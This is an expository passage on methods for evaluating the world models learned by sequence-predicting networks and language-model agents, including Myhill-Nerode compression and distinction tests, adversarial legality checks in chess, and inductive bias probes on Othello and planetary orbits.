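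*R-WoM* (2025) instead asks the model to pick the real next observation from two candidates. The wrong candidate is the most similarly worded observation from the same session. Accuracy exceeded 75 per cent overall, against 50 per cent for guessing. This format removes the need to decide which sentences mean the same thing, but it tests only the differences between the two candidates. If two shopping pages differ in both title and price, a model can choose correctly by predicting only the title.

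### The vocabulary of a language-model judge

A second language model can judge whether a prediction means the same as the real observation. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, September 2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge in an audit. The judge received the task, the current observation, the action, the real next observation and the prediction, and marked the prediction correct or incorrect. Prediction accuracy was the percentage marked correct over 1,200 transitions that were not in the training data.

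The instructions tell the judge to ignore wording and grade only the predicted effect of the action, such as arriving somewhere, opening a door, picking up an object, or heating, melting or mixing a substance. The prediction doesn't have to match details that nobody could have inferred beforehand, such as the contents of a container or a measured melting point, but it is wrong if it adds events that did not occur.

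These instructions merge observations as the cheap traffic camera does. All replies that report the same effect count as one outcome, and the evaluator supplies the list of effects. Two models that predict melting points of 5 and 500 degrees can get the same mark. The judge also has to decide what an agent could have inferred, which requires some understanding of the environment. A prediction that a fridge contains milk is uncertain but not arbitrary, and a log score would reward a well-judged probability.

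The judge may also make mistakes. Che and colleagues used the same language model to label cases in which an agent changed its mind about an action, and an independent review confirmed 40 of 60 such labels. They report no comparable check of the model's verdicts on predictions. The review covered a different task, so it does not give an error rate for those verdicts, but it is a reason to measure one.

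### Whether better prediction made agents act better

In the audit, Che and colleagues tested the common assumption that training an agent to predict its environment improves its actions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict next observations in ScienceWorld and in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They rewarded one version when its prediction resembled the real next observation, as measured by a separate text-similarity model. They rewarded a second version for matching observations from other situations, and a third at random. The table gives the percentages for ALFWorld, where the agent either saw a list of possible actions or had to write its own.

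| Training | Predictions judged correct | Success per attempt, actions listed | Success per attempt, no list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 11.5 | 0.0 |
| True observations | 57.0 | 37.3 | 9.0 |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3 | 34.6 | 14.5 |
| Random rewards | 52.8 | 30.4 | 14.3 |

Training on mismatched observations made the agent's predictions much worse but tripled its success rate when it had a list of actions. Without the list, this version did better than the one trained on true observations. All the trained versions spent less time repeating steps and compared actions more often, which may account for much of the improvement. Prediction accuracy also differed widely in ScienceWorld, at 71.7 per cent against 10.1, but no version succeeded in more than 2 per cent of attempts there, so the comparison provides little evidence about action.

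The result doesn't depend only on the judge. At 710 decision points in ALFWorld, the researchers measured how much more probability each model gave to the real next observation than to a mismatched one. On a logarithmic scale, this margin was about 13 bits larger for the model trained on true observations than for the one trained on mismatched observations. Even so, the two models chose similar actions after reasoning in words.

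This is good evidence that an agent's improvement after such training need not come from a better world model. It is weaker evidence against the value of accurate prediction, because the agents were not required to use their predictions when choosing an action. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that does use predictions to choose actions. An agent proposed four actions in ALFWorld, a world model predicted the next observation for each, and another network estimated the chance of eventual success from there. Choosing the action with the highest estimate succeeded in 61.7 per cent of games with an untrained world model, 66.4 per cent with a trained one, and 70.4 per cent with the real next observations. A majority vote among the four proposals succeeded in 56.9 per cent.

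Better prediction therefore helped when the agent's choice depended on it. The trained world model exactly predicted 99.7 per cent of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only about 26 per cent of those that revealed new objects. When Gao and colleagues removed these new objects from the real observations, success fell to 59.1 per cent. The audit's judge did not require predictions to match such details, so its accuracy figure would leave out much of what was useful to this agent.

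The next observation may not be the best target for prediction. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) argues that this target depends on what the environment happens to reveal, and instead trains agents to predict the changes they need to know about before acting. Compared with training on next observations, this raised success rates by up to 6.3 percentage points in ALFWorld and 6.2 in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The gain comes from replacing a neutral record of the environment with a vocabulary suited to the task. An evaluator who judges a model by the decisions it supports makes a similar choice.

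### Long rollouts

Planning often requires predicting many steps ahead. In a rollout, each predicted observation becomes part of the history for the next prediction, so an early mistake can cause later ones. One-step tests don't measure this because they supply the real history at every step. Summing log scores over a recorded sequence shows how small losses add up, with 0.01 bits per step becoming 1 bit over 100 steps, but it doesn't measure what the model would predict after its own mistakes.

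If errors were independent, a model that predicts each step correctly 98.6 per cent of the time would complete 30 steps without error in about 66 per cent of rollouts. Li and colleagues measured the effect of such errors by letting agents act inside a fine-tuned world model and then replaying the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the success rate of agents that acted directly in the real environment. This ratio averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld and 0.91 in ScienceWorld but only 0.67 in WebShop, where search results vary widely. Starting the rollouts from real search results raised the WebShop ratio for GPT-4o from 0.56 to nearly 1.

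The ratio is a rough guide to accuracy, since a plan can succeed even if the world model got several replies wrong. The ratio can also be high when few tasks succeed. GPT-4o-mini had a perfect ratio of 1.00 in ALFWorld, where it completed 7.7 per cent of its tasks both ways.

### Which situations enter the average

Every accuracy figure is an average over situations that someone has to choose, and the choice can change which model ranks higher. Suppose one model of a house has an average loss of 0.1 bits per prediction in the kitchen and 1 bit in the garage, while another has a loss of 0.3 bits in both. If 90 per cent of the test predictions are made in the kitchen and the rest in the garage, the first model's average loss is 0.19 bits and it ranks higher. If the predictions are split equally, its average loss is 0.55 bits and the second model ranks higher. The ranking is the same for every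 choice of situations only if one model is at least as good as the other in all of them.

The agent that collects the data partly determines this choice. Li and colleagues trained one ScienceWorld model on 4,000 sessions by GPT-4o and another on 1,000 sessions from each of four agents. For GPT-4o-mini, which was not among the four, the replay ratio was 0.49 with the first model and 0.81 with the second. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was among them, it was 0.87 with the first and 0.75 with the second, so neither model was more reliable for both agents.

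An agent that keeps learning also changes the situations it meets. In ScienceWorld, Gao and colleagues found that a frozen world model became less accurate as the agent's behaviour changed. Late in training, the system's strongest preferences between two actions agreed with the real outcomes 53 to 64 per cent of the time when they were based on the frozen model, and 88 to 93 per cent of the time when they were based on a continually updated model.

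The evaluator must also decide what information to give the model before each prediction. Li and colleagues report 99.9 per cent exact matches in ALFWorld, far above the 26 per cent that Gao and colleagues found for newly revealed objects. But Li and colleagues gave their model a full description of the starting state, so it could predict what was in a closed drawer. Even with that description, a score from recorded sessions covers only the actions taken in those sessions. If nobody in the recordings put a metal spoon in the microwave, a model's wrong prediction that the spoon would warm up gently doesn't lower its score.

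## Testing which histories the model treats as the same situation

An evaluator can check whether a model tracks the state by comparing how it continues two different histories. The evaluator doesn't need to name the states, because two histories lead to the same state if exactly the same futures can follow each.

Suppose a drinks machine takes 50p and £1 coins, charges £1.50 and rejects any coin that would take the credit above that price. The evaluator records each accepted coin and each drink that comes out. Inserting two 50p coins and inserting one £1 coin are different histories, but they lead to the same state because the same events can follow both. A person would call this state "£1 of credit", but the test doesn't require the model to store it that way.

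Looking one event ahead doesn't always distinguish two states. A machine with no credit and a machine holding 50p both accept either coin next. They differ only at the second event, since a £1 coin followed by a drink is possible only if the machine already holds 50p.

### Defining states by their futures

A deterministic finite automaton is a machine with a finite number of states, in which each event leads from one state to exactly one next state. Two histories are equivalent, and belong to the same group, if every continuation is either possible after both or impossible after both. In 1957, John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved what is now called the Myhill-Nerode theorem, that a finite automaton can exactly describe an environment if and only if its histories form finitely many such groups. The smallest such automaton has one state per group, and it is unique apart from the names of its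 states. The drinks machine has four groups of possible histories, for credits of nothing, 50p, £1 and £1.50, and a fifth group for histories that cannot happen.

The theorem determines the states only after the evaluator has chosen the observables. For example, an evaluator might hear coins drop but be unable to tell a 50p from a £1. After two coins a drink may come next, but after one coin it can't. For this evaluator, two 50p coins and one £1 coin lead to different states, although they led to the same state before.

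An automaton of this kind records what is possible but not how likely it is. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) define causal states, which group two histories together only if they give every future the same probability. One can find these states by grouping histories according to the probabilities of the next observation, then splitting the groups according to the next two observations, and so on. For processes whose statistics do not change over time, they prove that no other representation of the past predicts better, and that any representation that predicts equally well either needs more memory or is essentially the same.

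Exact grouping can produce infinitely many states even in a simple case. Suppose someone secretly picks one of two coins and tosses it repeatedly. One coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. The chance of heads on the next toss depends on the tosses so far and can take infinitely many values. But this chance determines every other prediction. For example, the chance that the next two tosses are both heads is always 0.09 less than the chance that the next one is.

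Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, build models on this principle. They imagine a table with a row for every history and a column for every test, where a test is a sequence of actions and observations that one could try. Each entry is the probability of seeing the test's observations if one takes its actions after that history. If every other column is a weighted sum of the same k columns, the predictions for those k tests can serve as the state. For the coins, k is 2, and the tests can be "heads next" and "tails next". The model doesn't need a variable for which coin the person picked. They also point to a system with k = 3 that no model with finitely many hidden states can describe, so an evaluator who insisted on a finite list of hidden states would have no answer key for it.

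Computer scientists also use a stricter test, bisimulation, which compares internal states instead of histories. Two states are bisimilar if, for every step available from one, the other has a step with the same label, and the two steps again lead to bisimilar states. Suppose one hot-drinks machine lets customers choose tea or coffee after paying, while another selects one of the two itself when the customer pays and offers only that. Both machines allow the sequences "pay, tea" and "pay, coffee", but they are not bisimilar, because after payment the second machine has only one option. In a deterministic automaton, bisimilar states are those with the same futures. Probabilistic versions also require equal chances of moving into each group of bisimilar states. Bisimulation requires a list of states and steps, so it suits a world model written as a program better than a network that an evaluator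 knows only by its outputs.

### Sequence compression and sequence distinction

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) derives two tests for models that predict sequences from the Myhill-Nerode theorem. The tests assume that the true environment is a deterministic finite automaton. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every token a probability above a threshold ε, usually 0.01.

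The sequence compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state. The model fails if it accepts some continuation after one history but not the other. The sequence distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model can tell them apart.

For the second test, the researchers define the Myhill-Nerode boundary between two states as the set of all continuations that are possible from the first state and impossible from the second, but would be possible from both without their last event. Suppose the first history ends with the sale of a drink, so the machine has no credit, and the second consists of a single 50p coin. The boundary contains the three ways of paying exactly £1.50: 50p then £1, £1 then 50p, and three 50p coins. Each is possible with no credit but would overpay a machine that already holds 50p.

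Boundary recall is the share of this true boundary that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. Boundary precision is the share of the model's own boundary, calculated from what it accepts, that is really possible from the first state and impossible from the second.

A model whose only mistake is to allow three more 50p coins after the second history misses one of the three true differences, so its recall is ⅔. Every difference it draws is real, so its precision is 1. Another model wrongly predicts a drink once the second machine has received one more 50p coin, so it rejects a further coin that the machine would accept. Its recall is 1 because it still rejects all three overpayments, but its precision is ⅔ because it treats "50p, 50p" as impossible after the second history. In the compression test the true boundary is empty, so recall is undefined and Vafa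 and colleagues report only precision.

### A model that knows nothing about the board

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the whole automaton if, after every history, it accepts exactly the next tokens that are possible. Researchers commonly check what percentage of a model's predicted next tokens is legal. A model can score almost perfectly on this check without having recovered any of the automaton, even though the proof seems to support using it.

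Their example is a variant of Connect-4 in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to play in a full column. A model that ignores the game and always gives each column a probability of one seventh will therefore pick a legal move whenever no column is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 disks, so no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3 per cent, of positions.

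The model accepts every continuation after every history, so its boundary recall is zero for every pair of different positions, while its compression score is perfect. An evaluator therefore needs both tests. Longer continuations help only if they distinguish the two positions. For one pair of boards that Vafa and colleagues illustrate, the shortest sequence that separates them has four moves, but about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both.

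### The streets of Manhattan

The researchers used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as an origin, a destination, a list of compass directions and an end marker. One training set contained 2.9 million shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides from 2014. Another contained 31 million routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and a third contained 91 million random walks. On each set they trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next direction. The model for shortest routes had 89.3 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the other two had 1.5 billion each.

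The models looked successful because between 96 and 99 per cent of their routes for new pairs of intersections were valid, and 97 per cent of those from the first model were the shortest possible. The table compares two older checks with the new tests. Here, a state consists of the current intersection and the destination, and the probe reads the current intersection from the network's activations.

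| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe accuracy | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The model trained on random walks separated different states almost perfectly, but when two histories led to the same state, it treated them as different half of the time. Its compression precision was 100 per cent when the researchers looked only one turn ahead, so the failures appeared only in longer continuations. For the model trained on shortest routes, compression was worse at intersections with more two-way streets.

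The compression test is very strict because a pair failed if any of its 30 sampled continuations produced a disagreement. If each continuation had 50 tokens and each token had an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of a disagreement, about 53 per cent of pairs would fail. A score of 0.50 could therefore reflect either rare errors or a badly wrong map.

Vafa and colleagues addressed this possibility by reconstructing a map from 6,400 of each model's routes. Their algorithm kept the intersections in their true places and used real streets wherever it could. When a route included an impossible turn, the algorithm added a street chosen to make as much of the remaining route as possible valid. In the random-walk model's map, some streets ran in a different direction from their labels, and some would need flyovers. The researchers then added random errors to valid routes at the model's own error rate.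 The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, which suggests that the model's errors were not just random slips. The reconstructed map is weaker evidence about what the network contains, because the algorithm had to turn errors into streets and failed to fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes.

In a more practical test, the researchers added detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. With a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each step, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent for the model trained on shortest routes, and from 96 to 52 per cent for the one trained with traffic. With a 10 per cent chance, the shares fell to 8 and 3 per cent. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time when half the turns were detours.

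A model used for navigation has to represent the streets accurately, and a 99 per cent success rate on ordinary trips doesn't reveal that this one fails to. The model can still be fairly defended as a predictor of its training data. It was trained only on shortest routes, so one could argue that it has learned how efficient drivers behave, and that a driver who has just taken a random turn is outside what it was meant to predict.

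### Othello and seating puzzles

A model can pass these tests. Vafa and colleagues applied them to two existing models of the board game Othello, whose activations other researchers had probed for a representation of the board. The model trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 for compression precision, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall. The model trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 on the same measures. These scores depend only on which moves a model accepts. Tests after fine-tuning measure whether the model also relies on the board when it learns something new.

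Part of the second model's low score may reflect strategy. Champions avoid bad moves, so a model trained on their games may give a legal but foolish move a probability below 1 per cent, which counts as rejecting it. This can't explain the detour results, which count only illegal play. When each step had a 10 per cent chance of being a random legal move, the championship model completed 5 per cent of its games without an illegal move, while the synthetic model completed 97 per cent.

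The researchers also tested eight language models from 2023 and 2024 on puzzles about seating three people in three chairs. Each statement, such as "person A is in seat 1", rules out some arrangements, and the state is the set of arrangements that remain. The researchers could not obtain token probabilities from every model, so they asked each model whether a further statement was consistent with the earlier statements.

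GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but its compression precision was 0.21 and its distinction recall 0.56. Across the eight models, compression precision ranged from 0.08 for Llama 2 (70B) to 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 (110B), and no model's distinction recall exceeded 0.57. Here too, a pair of histories failed if the model's judgments differed on any of five sampled statements. A model that judged 84 per cent of statements correctly, with independent errors, would have a compression precision of about 0.21. GPT-4's precision is therefore compatible with a model that usually judges statements correctly but makes enough errors that its judgments often differ within a pair. The scores are also weak evidence about current language models, which are far more capable.

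### How much depends on the threshold

Trained networks give every token at least a tiny probability, so the results depend on the threshold ε at which a token counts as accepted. Vafa and colleagues repeated the Manhattan tests with other values of ε. The table gives the scores for the random-walk model, including those from a separate run at ε = 0.01.

| Threshold ε | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
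|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

At the lowest threshold, the model accepts almost everything after every history, much like the Connect-4 model that ignores the board. Its compression looks excellent, but it no longer distinguishes states. At the highest threshold, a legal turn with moderate probability can be just above the threshold after one history and just below it after another.

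Vafa and colleagues correctly conclude that the model is incoherent at every threshold, since none gives a perfect score on all three measures. But the degree of incoherence varies a great deal. At a threshold of 0.0001, the scores are 0.79, 1.00 and 0.97, which suggests a much better map than the 0.50 in their main results. The ranking of the models is more stable. The random-walk model also did best overall when they accepted only a model's few most probable tokens instead of using a fixed threshold.

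An evaluator could compare the probabilities themselves, as in the definition of causal states, but two histories that allow the same moves may not make those moves equally likely. For example, the same chess position can arise in a beginner's game or a grandmaster's, and a model that predicts different replies in the two games may be correct in both cases.

### Searching for an illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the threshold by looking only at the move a model chooses. They call a model sound if its choice is legal after every legal history that allows a further move. A single counterexample proves a model is unsound, so they built adversaries to find one.

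In a test of the method on chess, an adversary played white and made only legal moves, while the model played black. The strongest adversary considered each of its legal moves and picked the one after which the model gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. An adversary won if the model made an illegal move or wrongly declared the game over. Each model played from 1,000 openings taken from its own training data.

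Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models on up to 16 million games, some random and some played by people or chess engines. In ordinary test games, the models trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 per cent of the time. None of the 24 was sound, and the adversary defeated most of them in nearly every game. For example, it succeeded in 97 per cent of games against a model trained to predict the next token in 10 million random games. An opponent that moved at random succeeded in 67 per cent. An opponent that chose the legal move the model considered least likely, as Vafa and colleagues had done for their harder detours, succeeded in only 52 per cent.

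The most robust models were trained to predict the next token in large sets of expert or human games. The adversary succeeded in just under 40 per cent of games against the model trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Its success rate rose to 86 per cent when each side first made 30 random legal moves. The model had apparently avoided errors by keeping the game close to positions in its training data.

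This is the opposite of the result for Manhattan and Othello, where random training data produced the better models. The results may differ because the tests measure different things. Vafa and colleagues check whether a model accepts the full range of legal continuations, and random data show more of that range. Balogh and Jelasity check only the model's preferred move, and a model trained on good players' games can give a sensible move high probability without distinguishing the other legal moves from illegal ones.

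Some failures came from the length of the game. Balogh and Jelasity trained half of the models to spread their probability evenly over all legal tokens. Many of these models failed abruptly once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in the training data. The model with 99.98 per cent legal moves was one of them, and even an opponent moving at random beat it 91 per cent of the time. The rules for moving a piece do not depend on the length of the game, so a model that had learned them should not fail at that point.

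The method tests only whether a model is sound, meaning that it produces only valid sequences, which is half of what Vafa and colleagues measure. A chess model that never generated castling moves could still be sound, because it would never castle illegally, but boundary recall could reveal the gap. Balogh and Jelasity defend the narrower aim by citing a 1967 theoretical result that no learner can be guaranteed to recover a language exactly from examples alone, even if a finite automaton could describe it. Learning to produce only valid sequences, however, is possible in principle.

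The evaluator must also decide how the model turns probabilities into moves. In the main experiments, the model always selected the most probable token. When the researchers let it sample from the four most probable tokens, the adversary's success against the Lichess model rose to 65 per cent. A failed search doesn't prove that the model always plays legal moves, since a better adversary might have found an illegal one.

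### What the evaluator has to know about the world

All of these tests require the evaluator to know which futures are possible. Vafa and colleagues used the true automaton to find histories that lead to the same state. Balogh and Jelasity need only a list of the legal moves after each history, and their method also works in environments too complex for a finite automaton. Nobody has a true automaton or a list of legal moves for a kitchen.

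An evaluator with access to an unknown environment could try the same continuations after two histories and see whether the results differ. In a deterministic environment, one difference proves that the histories lead to different states. However many continuations match, a longer one might still separate the states, unless the evaluator knows a limit on the number of states. In an automaton with n states, any two states that differ can be told apart by some continuation of fewer than n events. This guarantee is useful for the drinks machine but not for the Manhattan task, which has about 21 million states. In a physical environment, trying one continuation changes the situation, so the evaluator has to recreate the history before trying the next.

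An evaluator can sometimes recognise equivalent histories without knowing the automaton. Turning a lamp on and off again leaves a room almost as it was, so it shouldn't change a household robot's predictions about the door. But it wears the bulb slightly, so the resulting state isn't exactly the same as if nobody had touched the lamp. The evaluator therefore has to decide which future events to compare, and over what period, before counting a difference between the model's predictions as an error.

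## Testing what the model learns from a few new examples

The tests on Manhattan's streets and on chess examine a trained model as it is. An evaluator can also teach the model something new and see how it generalises. Suppose we label a few histories of the drinks machine 0 or 1 and have the model label the rest. Many rules would fit those few examples. A model that tracks credit would tend to give the same label to all histories that leave £1 in the machine, while a cruder model might label each history by its last coin. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to adopt when many fit the examples.

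Every learner favours some rules over others. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, all learners do equally well on unseen cases when we average over all possible rules. A learner that generalises well in one world must therefore favour rules that suit that world. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a test for world models.

### The inductive bias probe

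Their test, the inductive bias probe, has four steps:

1. The evaluator postulates a set of states and a function φ that assigns a state to every input, such as a history of coins and drinks.
2. The evaluator generates many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state. For example, a coin toss can decide whether each state gets 0 or 1.
3. The evaluator fits a fresh copy of the model to each dataset.
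4. Each copy makes predictions for the same unlabelled inputs, and the evaluator records which inputs get matching predictions.

A small dataset may not determine the correct label for every state, so the probe doesn't score predictions as right or wrong. For example, if the dataset contains no history with £1 of credit, the model can give that state either label, as long as it gives the same one to every history in the state.

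The first score, R-IB, measures the inductive bias towards respecting state. It is the probability that two inputs in the same state get the same prediction. The second, D-IB, measures the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, and is 1 minus the probability that two inputs in different states get the same prediction. If m_D is the model after fitting dataset D, then

R-IB = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)),

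D-IB = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

Four histories of the drinks machine lead to two states. Histories A ("50p, 50p") and B ("£1") both leave £1 of credit, while C ("50p") and D ("£1, 50p, drink, 50p") both leave 50p. The table shows the predictions of a model that uses only the last coin, after it has learned from each of four datasets that together cover every way of labelling the two states.

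| Label for £1 credit | Label for 50p credit | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A and B match in two of the four rows, and C and D match in all four, so R-IB is 6/8 = 0.75. The four pairs from different states match in 12 of 16 comparisons and differ in the other 4, so D-IB is 4/16 = 0.25. A model that based its predictions on credit would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.5, because the two states have the same label in half of the datasets.

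A useless model can do as well as this on either score alone. A model that always predicts 0 has an R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of 0, and one that guesses at random has an expected score of 0.5 on both. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

### Renaming states and regrouping them

Both scores use φ only to check whether two inputs share a state, so calling £1 of credit "state 7" doesn't change either score. Miller's change of vocabulary doesn't either, because the vocabulary with "Minnesotan" describes the same eight states of the weather as the one with "rainy". An evaluator can also label the discs on an Othello board by color or by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is. This choice affects the results of a probe on activations but not R-IB or D-IB.

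The evaluator still has to decide which histories share a state. An evaluator who believed that the drinks machine's state depends only on the last coin would put A, C and D in one state and B in another. If the datasets were labelled that way, the model that uses only the last coin would get the best possible scores. The finite-state scores therefore depend on how the evaluator groups histories, though not on how the evaluator names the states.

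### What changes when states are continuous

A planet's position and velocity vary continuously, so two orbits almost never reach exactly the same state. If the labels could be any function of the state, the labels for some states would give no information about the labels for others, even to a learner that knew every state. The evaluator therefore also chooses a set of allowed functions, such as linear functions or functions with a limited rate of change.

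The general version of the probe asks how well one can guess the model's output for one input from its output for another. This is the extrapolative predictability of the pair:

I(x, x′) = −min_h E_D[ℓ(h(m_D(x)), m_D(x′))],

where ℓ is a loss such as squared error and h is the best guessing rule from a set that the evaluator allows. In the simplest case, h just repeats the first output. If three copies of the model predict 2, 5 and 1 for one orbit and 2, 4 and 1 for another, the average squared difference is ⅓, so the predictability is −⅓. Zero is the highest possible value.

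The evaluator then calculates the same quantity for an oracle, a learner that receives the true states and picks the admissible function that best fits each dataset. The evaluator bins pairs of inputs by the oracle's value and plots the model's average value in each bin. If the model generalises as the oracle does, the points lie on the diagonal.

Choosing which functions are admissible makes the score depend on vocabulary again. A planet's distance r from its sun and the quantity 1/r² determine each other, so they divide orbits into the same states. But a linear function of one is not a linear function of the other. A model that generalises smoothly in 1/r² could therefore differ from an oracle restricted to linear functions of r, even though both distinguish the same states.

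### Planets without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues applied the general version to planetary motion. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on these 20 billion tokens to predict the next position. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps ahead.

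The researchers assumed that the state consists of the relative position, relative velocity and masses of the planet and sun. They created 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which the output was a random linear function of the state, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset. The fine-tuned copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

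A light planet's mass, which is part of the postulated state, hardly affects its path around a heavy sun, so the recorded positions contain little information about it. This could explain the model's poor results. In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model on pairs of bodies with masses in the same range. They also gave it two labelled points from each orbit before it predicted the rest, which makes constant quantities such as mass easier to infer. The model still did poorly.

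A more direct test used gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as F ∝ m₁m₂/r². The researchers fine-tuned the original transformer on the true force vectors at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits of our solar system. It predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly. A simple method did well by averaging the forces at the two labelled points whose true states were most similar to that of the point being predicted, so the examples contained enough information to predict the rest.

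To see what law the model's predictions followed, they fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated two-body systems. They then ran symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of the predictions and got five different formulas. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when they ran it on predictions made from the true states.

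Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructed a different law for each galaxy. This goes too far, because the five samples were random selections from one test set and the same fine-tuned model made all the predictions. The formulas more likely differ because no short formula fits the predictions well, which is still evidence that the transformer isn't using Newton's law.

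The researchers also gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions from five solar systems. For each system, the prompt included the strength of the force at ten of the 450 points, without identifying it as a force. Most of the models' predictions were poor too, but this was a small experiment on models from 2025.

### Othello boards with the same legal moves

For worlds with a finite number of states, the researchers used Othello and a lattice, which is a line of two to five positions where an agent moves left, right or stays put. They compared a transformer with four networks that update a running memory after each token (RNN, LSTM, Mamba and Mamba-2). After training, the move the models ranked most likely was legal at least 99 per cent of the time in Othello and always on the five-position lattice.

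On that lattice, the transformer scored lowest (0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB) and the LSTM scored highest (0.78 and 0.92). Scores were higher on shorter lines. The next table gives the Othello scores and each network's accuracy after fine-tuning on two new tasks. In Majority Tiles, the network predicts whether black or white has more discs on the board. In Edge Balance, it predicts whether black has more discs along the edges.

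| Network | Trained on Othello first? | R-IB | D-IB | Majority Tiles (%) | Edge Balance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | no | 0.23 | 0.99 | 75.5 | 81.6 |
| RNN | yes | 0.63 | 0.80 | 79.2 | 96.4 |
| LSTM | no | 0.44 | 0.68 | 78.6 | 95.3 |
| LSTM | yes | 0.56 | 0.61 | 90.1 | 98.2 |
| Transformer | no | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75.4 | 96.7 |
| Transformer | yes | 0.70 | 0.62 | 95.6 | 99.6 |
| Mamba | no | 0.30 | 0.93 | 81.6 | 95.2 |
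| Mamba | yes | 0.68 | 0.73 | 93.7 | 98.9 |
| Mamba-2 | no | 0.47 | 0.90 | 82.1 | 96.9 |
| Mamba-2 | yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 97.0 | 99.5 |

To find out what the trained networks use instead of the board, the researchers calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different boards that allow the same next moves and for pairs that allow different ones. The transformer scored 0.46 on the first group and 0.63 on the second. The other four networks also separated boards less often when the legal moves were the same, and so did all five on the lattice. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the whole board, the reconstructions often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right next moves.

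This pattern makes sense for networks trained to predict one move at a time. Similarly, looking one event ahead in the drinks machine does not distinguish no credit from 50p. But legal moves cannot fully explain the pattern, because the networks still gave different predictions for many boards with the same legal moves.

The scores also depend on the number of examples in each small dataset. With 10 examples, the Othello transformer had an R-IB of 0.86 and a D-IB of 0.36, and with 500 it had an R-IB of 0.58 and a D-IB of 0.85. Its R-IB was the highest of the five networks with 10 examples but only the third highest with 500, so an evaluator has to choose the number of examples before ranking models.

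### Do the scores predict performance on new tasks?

If the probe detects a world model, networks with higher scores should learn new tasks about the same world more easily. Vafa and colleagues tested this by combining the scores as R-IB/(1 − D-IB), which rises when either score improves, and comparing this ratio with accuracy on three new Othello tasks. The correlations were positive on all three, at 0.48 for Majority Tiles, 0.65 for a task comparing the top and bottom halves of the board, and 0.96 for Edge Balance.

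However, the paper gives these correlations without their signs. The last one, calculated from the published scores of all ten networks, is −0.96, so networks with higher ratios tended to perform worse. Much of this correlation comes from the untrained RNN, which has the lowest accuracy on Edge Balance and a ratio of about 23, while every other network's ratio is below 5. Without it, the correlation is about −0.43.

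The transformer shows most clearly why the data don't support the combined score. Training on Othello left its R-IB almost unchanged and lowered its D-IB, yet raised its accuracy on Majority Tiles from 75.4 to 95.6 per cent. R-IB alone, however, has a positive correlation of about 0.77 with accuracy on Edge Balance, so respecting state may help with new tasks. Both conclusions rest on a small sample of ten networks.

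Probing a model's activations gives better evidence of a link between the accuracy of its world model and how much it gains from later training. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta and Leslie (2025) trained transformers on Rubik's Cubes and used probes to measure how well they represented the cube. With a fixed amount of fine-tuning data, networks with more accurate representations improved more from later reinforcement learning, which rewards successful solutions.

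### Does fine-tuning destroy what it is meant to measure?

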